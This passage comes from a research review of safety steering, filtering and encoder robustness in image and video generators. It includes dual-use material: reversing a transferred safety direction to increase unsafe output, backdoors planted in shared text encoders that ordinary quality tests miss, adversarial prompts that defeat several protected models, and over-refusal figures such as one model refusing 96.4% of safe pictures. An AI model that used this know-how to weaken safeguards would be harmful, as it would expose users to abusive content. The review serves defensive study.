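| Copyright and trademarks | 73.0% | 33.0% |
| Pornography | 44.7% | 13.4% |
| Sequential action risk | 41.8% | 9.1% |
| Gore | 74.9% | 5.3% |
| Public figures | 10.0% | 2.0% |
| Average | 48.9% | 12.6% |

On ZeroScopeT2V, the average fell from 68.1% to 9.9%, compared with 43.1% for SAFREE. The paper also compares its 12.6% on Open-Sora with 25.5% for NullSCE, a fine-tuning method, but NullSCE has no result for gore. On the four categories with results for both, the paper's method averages 14.4% and NullSCE averages 25.5%.

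The low-rank step helped less than the vector. For pornography, the vector alone lowered the rate from 44.7% to 18.0%, and adding the low-rank step lowered it further to 13.4%. The figure for sequential actions is less informative than it looks, because GPT-4o judged the videos frame by frame. This can reveal a toddler at an open window, but not harm that is apparent only from the order of the frames.

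Friedrich and colleagues got no detectable benefit from a similar projection on a text encoder's embeddings. They used one direction for all unsafe content, whereas Facchiano and colleagues use one per concept, and this may explain the difference in results better than the location of the edit does. Editing ZeroScopeT2V's text encoder with a version of UCE did reduce sexual content, to 8.9%, about as much as the refusal vector did (9.1%). But UCE damaged the videos much more, raising Fréchet Video Distance, the video counterpart of FID, from 61.0 to 103.3, while the refusal vector raised it only to 63.5.

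A single refusal vector takes about 0.4 GPU-hours to calculate and adds no time to generation. In Open-Sora, it had little effect on average video quality, as measured by a distance score where lower is better. The score went from 164.5 to 160.4. Combining five vectors did more damage, raising the score from 220.5 to 579.4 for prompts about dangerous actions.

The quality scores also come from the unsafe categories, so they are weak evidence about ordinary requests. Some of the gore pairs remove the blood and also change "in the darkness" to "in the light", so the resulting vector might brighten a harmless night scene.

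### Checks before, during and after generation

Commercial services add checks around the generator. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), users could not upload videos at launch, and OpenAI limited uploads of pictures showing realistic people. The service also blocked text requests for public figures and allowed depictions of other real people only with their consent. These rules address risks that the wording of a prompt may not reveal.

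OpenAI tested its output checks on videos from a version of Sora 2 without safety training. The share of unsafe videos the checks caught ranged from 95.1% for violence and gore to 99.7% for self-harm. They passed between 94.6% and 99.1% of harmless videos.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the 90.7% unsafe rate that Zou and colleagues report for Sora 2. A broader definition of "unsafe" might explain much of the gap for violence, but it could hardly do so for pornography, where their rate was 96%. They may have accessed Sora 2 through a service with weaker filters. The discrepancy is now mainly of historical interest because OpenAI closed the Sora app in April 2026 and scheduled developer access to end in September, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

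Google filters Veo's training data and adds filters and watermarks to the finished product, according to Google DeepMind's *Veo 3 Tech Report*. Its newer Gemini Omni Flash, from May 2026, accepts any combination of text, images, audio and video, according to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* (2026). Google withheld speech editing at launch. Combining a chat model with a video generator might help text refusals carry over to video, but a check on the text prompt alone would miss anything in the image, audio or video inputs.

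As with live speech, a company can't finish checking live video before the user sees it. In September 2026, Runway described a system for the real-time generators it was preparing to release (McDowell, 2026, *Moderation in Real Time*). The system checks the user's inputs first, then sends frames to a fast classifier while the video plays, and stops the stream if it finds a problem. Each check takes less than half a second on average. In testing, the input check blocked the most problematic content, but borderline requests sometimes produced a glimpse of nudity before the stream stopped.

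Runway then checks the whole video before the user can download or share it, because frames that look harmless separately may be harmful together. This check can stop the video from spreading, but the person who requested it has already watched it.

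## Do shared embeddings spread safety, weaknesses or both?

Shared embeddings can spread both safety and weaknesses. A direction that separates safe prompts from unsafe ones in one language model also works in an unrelated text encoder, after a simple conversion between the two. Weaknesses appear to spread most easily between generators that use the same encoder, and a repair to that encoder can spread to those generators too.

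### Similar embeddings and identical encoders

According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, capable models converge on much the same internal representation of the world, even when they are trained separately. If so, a safety direction learned in one model should work in another, once someone has worked out how their representations correspond.

Some generators are more closely connected because they load the same encoder. Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux.1 all use the CLIP ViT-L/14 text encoder, some alongside other encoders. Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage-2.1 both use Qwen2.5-VL. If a shared encoder encodes a prompt incorrectly, every generator that relies on it receives the same error.

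Earlier evidence suggested that language models are similar enough for directions to transfer between them. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, moved steering vectors for various concepts from one language model to another. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues did the same with safe behaviour, and found that models of different sizes have roughly matching representations when they learn from similar data. Transfer to an image generator whose encoder was never trained to chat is a harder case.

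### Moving a safety direction into an image generator

Poppi and colleagues tested this with three source models (Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3.5-9B) and four image generators. They needed unsafe prompts only for the source model.

They first computed the safety direction from their 1,000 matched prompt pairs, averaging the source model's last-layer vectors over each prompt's tokens. With $\mu(h_s(x))$ for that average, $x_i^+$ for a safe prompt and $x_i^-$ for its unsafe partner, the safety direction is

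$$\mathbf{v}_s=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mu\big(h_s(x_i^+)\big)-\mu\big(h_s(x_i^-)\big)\Big].$$

This vector means nothing to the generator's text encoder, which may use a different number of dimensions and a different scale. The researchers therefore ran 27,000 harmless texts, taken from Wikipedia articles and photo captions, through both models. They used 80% of them to fit a map from one set of vectors to the other, and the rest for tuning and checks. In the version based on ridge regression, the map is the matrix $W$ that minimises

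$$\big\|W\tilde H_s-\tilde H_t\big\|^2+\lambda\,\|W\|^2,$$

where the columns of $\tilde H_s$ and $\tilde H_t$ are the source and target vectors for the harmless texts, after subtracting each model's average. The second term discourages extreme values in $W$.

A map fitted this way can shrink or stretch a vector, so the next step resets the length:

$$\mathbf{v}_t=\beta\,\|\mathbf{v}_s\|\,\frac{W\mathbf{v}_s}{\|W\mathbf{v}_s\|}.$$

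Here $\beta$ is the typical length of the harmless texts' vectors in the target divided by their typical length in the source. When a user enters a prompt, the software adds the result to the embedding of every token, with a strength $\alpha$:

$$\hat h_t=h_t+\alpha\,\mathbf{v}_t.$$

Suppose both models use two-dimensional vectors. The source model places the bloody boxer at (6.0, 8.0) and the resting boxer at (6.3, 8.4), so the safety direction is (0.3, 0.4), with a length of 0.5. The map turns this into (0.04, −0.03). If harmless texts have a typical length of 10 in the source and 2 in the target, $\beta$ is 0.2 and the new vector should have a length of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Doubling the mapped vector gives that length, at (0.08, −0.06). At a strength of 5, the software adds (0.4, −0.3) to each token.

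The resetting step matters in practice. Without it, the transferred directions still reduced unsafe output on Flux.1 Schnell, but by less and less consistently.

### Results against native and random directions

The table shows the share of unsafe pictures on I2P, with the CLIP score for harmless captions in brackets. A "native" direction comes from running the unsafe prompts through the target's own encoder. The "category names" row uses the target encoder's embedding of a list of six kinds of harm. The two transferred directions come from Llama. The strength was 3 for Z-Image-Turbo and 5 for the others.

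| Direction added | Flux.1 Schnell | Flux.1 Dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% (0.319) | 28.6% (0.309) | 38.4% (0.332) | 30.4% (0.319) |
| Random | 28.1% (0.313) | 29.9% (0.306) | 22.2% (0.279) | 17.1% (0.274) |
| Category names | 14.9% (0.296) | 17.9% (0.290) | 40.7% (0.331) | 28.3% (0.318) |
| Native | 8.5% (0.306) | 9.6% (0.296) | 16.3% (0.318) | 9.1% (0.288) |
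| Transferred, ridge map | 11.0% (0.306) | 12.4% (0.297) | 17.1% (0.319) | 10.5% (0.287) |
| Transferred, rotation only | 3.8% (0.308) | 3.5% (0.284) | 8.7% (0.297) | 0.2% (0.249) |

The two versions of Flux.1 give the clearest evidence of transfer. The ridge version of Llama's direction removed more than half of their unsafe pictures, while a random vector hardly changed their unsafe rates. The ridge version removed almost as many unsafe pictures as the native direction and reduced quality by about the same amount.

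Random vectors had a much larger effect on Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, so general damage could explain part of the improvement in those models. It probably isn't the main reason on Qwen-Image, because the transferred direction lowered the unsafe rate by more than the random vector did, yet lowered CLIP score only about a quarter as much. The evidence against general damage is weaker for Z-Image-Turbo, where the transferred direction lowered CLIP score by 0.032 and the random vector by 0.045. FID also worsened by similar amounts, from 31.7 to 42.2 with the transferred direction and to 45.8 with the random vector.

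The last row of the table uses a stricter map that can rotate vectors but not stretch them. Poppi and colleagues lead their project page with results from this version, including the fall from 30.4% to 0.2% on Z-Image-Turbo. But FID rose to 73.5 in that test, so many of the pictures had probably stopped following their prompts. On Flux.1 Schnell, the rotated direction beat the native one without extra loss of quality, which is surprising for a direction learned in a different model. The transferred vector may have been longer than the native one, in which case the same value of $\alpha$ would have pushed the embeddings further.

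Transfer may work slightly better between related models. With the ridge map, Qwen3.5-9B was the best source for Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, whose encoders are also Qwen models, and the worst for both versions of Flux.1. But its advantage on the Qwen-based generators was at most about 2 percentage points.

The directions also worked on 1,000 adversarial prompts from a separate benchmark. With Llama's direction and the ridge map, the unsafe rate fell from 27.9% to 6.4% on Flux.1 Schnell and from 30.3% to 7.5% on Qwen-Image. Random vectors lowered these rates only to 20.0% and 23.4%.

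These results seem to conflict with those of Friedrich and colleagues, who removed a similar direction from T5Gemma's embeddings and saw no benefit. But removing a direction takes away only as much of it as a prompt's embedding contains. At a strength of 5, Poppi and colleagues instead add roughly five times the average difference between an unsafe prompt and its safe partner, which can push an embedding well past the safe version.

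Such a strong push applies to every prompt, including harmless ones. The image of the boxer with a bleeding nose would probably show less blood or none. The CLIP scores don't measure how often this happens, because they come from ordinary captions, not from harmless requests that mention blood or weapons.

A single direction also has to cover very different kinds of harm. *When Safety Collides* (2026) calculates separate directions for sexual and violent content and finds that they diverge, so averaging them could cancel out part of each. Poppi and colleagues tried a separate direction for each of six categories on Flux.1 Schnell. Matching the direction to each prompt's category lowered the unsafe rate at a similar CLIP score. However, they took the categories from I2P's labels, and a real product would need a classifier to supply them.

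### A harm concept, not a refusal

These experiments transfer a concept of harm rather than refusal behavior. The paired prompts describe pictures, and the direction is the change in the source model's representation from the unsafe version to the safe one. The calculation doesn't consider whether the model would have accepted or refused either prompt. It also averages over every token of the prompt, while a refusal forms mostly at the end.

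The choice of targets supports the same conclusion. For Flux.1, the researchers steered only the T5 encoder, which has no refusal behavior, yet it responded to the transferred direction at least as well as the chat-trained encoders did. The steered generators also produce milder output instead of refusing requests.

The same method can also remove content unrelated to harm. Poppi and colleagues computed directions for eight public figures and 12 brands, using 50 pairs of captions for each, such as "a person walking in the rain" and "Taylor Swift walking in the rain". In their example pictures from Flux.1 Schnell, the celebrity or brand disappeared and most of the scene stayed. They published no success rates for this test, but the examples suggest that the method can transfer many kinds of concept, not only safety.

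The results therefore provide little evidence about the value of safety training. A base model trained on the same text, but never trained to refuse, might supply an equally good direction. Poppi and colleagues report no comparison between a base model and its safety-trained version. This comparison would take little compute because it doesn't require training the generator.

The researchers compared larger and smaller source models. If capable models converge, we might expect larger sources to transfer better. Llama 3.1-70B and Mixtral-8x7B preserved picture quality better than their smaller relatives but left more unsafe pictures, and Qwen3.5-27B performed about the same as the 9-billion-parameter version. The researchers suggest that larger models may spread the distinction between safe and unsafe over more directions, so an average captures less of it. These results are weak evidence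 against convergence, because the target was always Flux.1 Schnell, whose T5 encoder is fairly old.

### Steering video

Poppi and colleagues also transferred directions to Wan2.2, a video generator with a multilingual T5 encoder. They used 286 prompts from T2VSafetyBench, covering pornography, violence, gore, disturbing content and illegal activities. They report that the unsafe rate fell from about 75% to about 7% with Llama's direction and the rotation-only map.

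Comparing 75% with 7% overstates the benefit. The 75% is the unsafe rate at a strength of −3, where the software pushes the embeddings towards unsafe content, and the 7% is the rate at a strength of 5. The fair baseline is the rate at a strength of 0. The paper plots that rate in a chart, but neither the paper nor the project page gives the number. Negative steering normally raises the unsafe rate, so the true reduction is probably smaller than 68 percentage points.

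The comparison shows that the direction can be used to reduce or increase unsafe content. Anyone who can add the vector to an encoder could also subtract it, so a safety direction that transfers to other models could be used to weaken their safety too. The researchers acknowledge that the technique is dual-use.

Safety directions exist inside video generators as well as in their text encoders. *Pulling The REINS* (2026) steers the hidden states of nine open video models along one direction, calculated from examples labelled safe or unsafe. This improved safety on two benchmarks, for both text-to-video and image-to-video models. The paper doesn't test whether a direction taken from a language model would work in these hidden states.

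### Text refusals for pictures, video and speech

Refusal can carry over from text to other kinds of input. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) studied chat models that accept pictures or video and reply in text. The researchers computed refusal directions from text requests alone, much as Arditi and colleagues did, then strengthened those directions while the models processed pictures.

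In most layers, this made the models refuse unsafe pictures more often than safe ones. But it also caused many wrongful refusals. At one layer, Google's Gemma 3 refused 96.4% of safe pictures. The researchers found that pictures of any kind shifted the model's activations towards refusal.

Their method, MARS, corrects for this with pictures of random colours. These have no meaning, so their average activation $\mu$ captures what all pictures have in common. Let $h$ be the activation for a new input and $\hat d$ the refusal direction, with a length of one. MARS then applies

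$$\bar h=\begin{cases}h+r\,\hat d & \text{if } (h-\mu)\cdot\hat d>0,\\[2pt] h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here, $r$ is the distance from the corrected activation to the nearer of two average activations, one for written requests that the model accepted and one for those it refused. This keeps the change within the model's ordinary range of activations.

Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0) and the coloured pictures average (3, 1). A beach photograph at (2.9, 2) and one of a stabbing at (3.4, 1.5) both appear to point strongly towards refusal. Subtracting the average changes their first coordinates to −0.1 and 0.4, so MARS makes no adjustment for the beach photograph and makes the model more likely to refuse the stabbing photograph.

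The researchers asked five models to describe safe and unsafe pictures. They also tested four of the models on videos paired with harmless-looking requests. The table gives refusal rates before and after MARS.

| Model | Safe pictures | Unsafe pictures | Unsafe videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.1% → 1.3% | 18.2% → 43.3% | – |
| Molmo2 | 0.1% → 7.3% | 0.2% → 68.1% | 28.8% → 69.2% |
| InternVL 3.5 | 0.5% → 10.3% | 11.2% → 70.4% | 4.7% → 11.9% |
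| Qwen3-VL | 0.1% → 2.2% | 14.2% → 78.5% | 28.8% → 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.1% → 0.6% | 22.9% → 51.1% | 26.2% → 78.2% |

Without the correction for pictures, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe pictures. MARS barely changed four of the models' scores on general tests of visual reasoning, but Qwen3.5's score on one test, MMMU, fell from 50.8% to 38.2%. The paper calls this model's over-refusal modest, which is hard to reconcile with the loss of about a quarter of its correct answers on the test.

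Two other methods have the same aim. *SARSteer* (2025) applies the idea to models that listen to speech. It adds a written refusal to each harmful spoken request, measures how the activations change, and steers along that change. It also removes the part of the steering vector that resembles harmless requests, to limit over-refusal. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (Xu et al., 2025) instead changes how a model learns to read pictures. It uses related texts to guide how pictures are mapped to the language model's hidden states, and the model's text safeguards then cover pictures without safety training on them.

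These models all answer in text or speech, so a stronger refusal signal can change the reply. A text encoder doesn't reply, so MARS looks more promising for a prompt rewriter or for a unified model that examines a user's uploaded picture before generating an image.

### Weaknesses in a shared encoder

Adversarial prompts often work on more than one protected generator. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay and Semantic-Preserving Prompt Rewriting* (2024) found that 45% to 53% of the nudity prompts that defeated other protected models also defeated the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion. Of the violence prompts that defeated other protected models, 40% to 63% also defeated ESD. Among the prompts that defeated AdvUnlearn, 14% of the nudity prompts and 20% of the violence prompts worked on every model tested.

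A weakness in a shared encoder could explain these figures, but so could other factors. The protections were all designed for Stable Diffusion, so the systems probably shared most of the generator as well as the encoder. Some prompts may also describe harmful scenes in ways that any capable model would understand, whether or not the systems share a flaw.

*Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks* (2023) studied adversarial text that makes a generator replace one harmless object in a picture with another. Text that worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4 failed on version 2.1 and vice versa, and neither kind worked on DALL-E 3. The likely reason for the difference between the Stable Diffusion versions, according to the paper, is that their CLIP encoders were trained on different data. This fits the idea that such flaws are specific to an encoder, although the generators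 also differ.

A better test would use two generators that share an encoder and little else, such as Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage-2.1. If adversarial prompts transferred easily between those two but not to Z-Image-Turbo, which has a different encoder, the shared encoder would be the most likely cause.

Separately trained encoders can also share weaknesses. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) found that some weaknesses in how CLIP models process images carry across data, models and tasks. These could affect safety filters built on CLIP and generators that take a picture as input, and switching to a different CLIP model does not guarantee protection.

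Someone could also tamper with an encoder before others download it by adding a backdoor, a hidden change that makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger. Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *Tuning Just Enough* that compromising one of Stable Diffusion 3's three encoders was enough to replace an object in the picture. Changing the style or action required compromising two, and reliably replacing the whole scene required all three.

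Using several encoders therefore gives partial protection, since the intact ones still pass on the original request, but it also gives an attacker more files to tamper with. Ordinary quality tests would be unlikely to reveal the tampering, since FID was 24.5 for the clean model and at most 26.0 for the compromised ones when the trigger was absent. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (2026) proposes a more sensitive check. It compares pictures generated with clean and compromised encoders, with everything else frozen, to measure how far the meaning of prompts has shifted, including prompts unrelated to the attack.

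A backdoor spreads less widely than a flaw in the original encoder. It reaches only the people who install the altered copy, and a developer can avoid it by checking that the file matches the official release. That check doesn't protect against weaknesses already in the official release.

### Repairs that spread with the encoder

A retrained encoder can carry its protection into other generators. Farashah and colleagues showed this by moving encoders from Stable Diffusion 3.5 to FLUX.1-dev. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a similar test on more closely related models. Its method, S-GRACE, erases nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder. The encoder is then loaded, without further training, into three other models, including Protogen and DreamShaper, which are versions of Stable Diffusion that users have fine-tuned.

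| Generator | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100% | 12.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 95.7% | 22.7% |
| Protogen | 83.1% | 23.2% |
| DreamShaper | 90.1% | 44.0% |

The protection carried over to all three models but was weaker in each, especially DreamShaper. Fine-tuning may have made DreamShaper generate nudity from embeddings that the original generator would have turned into harmless images. Picture quality held up well in the three new models, where FID was slightly better and the CLIP score (×100) was at most one point lower.

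Safety classifiers can also work across generators that share an encoder. According to *SafeGuider* (2025), a classifier trained on CLIP's embeddings worked directly on Flux.1's CLIP encoder but needed retraining for its T5 encoder. So even if CLIP and T5 arrange meanings in similar patterns, a tool built for one won't work on the other's embeddings without retraining or a map like the one Poppi and colleagues fitted.

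Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, built a more general repair called LEAF. It makes CLIP's text encoder less sensitive to small changes in spelling, which can otherwise move an embedding a long way. Let $f_0$ be the original encoder and $f_\theta$ the one in training. For each caption $S$, training looks for the altered spelling $S'$ that does the most damage, and then reduces that damage:

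$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{S}\;\max_{S':\,d(S,S')\le k}\big\|f_0(S)-f_\theta(S')\big\|^2.$$

The distance $d$ counts inserted, deleted and replaced characters, and $k$ was 1 in training. The researchers excluded changes that turn a word into a different English word, because "boxer" and "boxes" should not have the same embedding. They trained on 80,000 captions.

The new encoder works with existing generators because it is always trained to match the original encoder's embedding of the correct spelling. The team loaded it into Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL without retraining either. With misspelled prompts, SDXL's pictures matched the intended captions clearly better than before. In a separate test, which involved sorting news stories by topic, accuracy under the most damaging one-character change rose from 44.7% to 60.1%. Accuracy at recognising photographs fell slightly, from 76.4% to 73.4%.

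LEAF makes an encoder more reliable but not necessarily safer. If someone misspells a request for a gory picture, LEAF moves the request's embedding closer to that of the correctly spelled version, so an unprotected generator would draw the gore more faithfully. LEAF improves safety when it is combined with a classifier that checks the embeddings or an encoder that no longer represents the harmful concept, because misspellings would be less likely to evade either one. It doesn't address prompts that express the same idea in different words.

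Repairs spread more slowly than the flaws they fix. Every generator that uses CLIP ViT-L/14 already has the encoder's weaknesses, but each developer has to choose to install a better version, and copies people have already downloaded stay as they are.

If many developers adopted the same repair, their models could also come to share a new weakness. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, studied chat models whose image encoders had been trained to resist adversarial images. Attacks designed for ordinary CLIP transferred poorly to these robust encoders, but attacks designed for one of them transferred better to the others. The researchers conclude that developers should aim for defences that are individually strong and have different weaknesses. They tested only image encoders, and it remains unclear whether robust text encoders such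 as LEAF's would share weaknesses in the same way.
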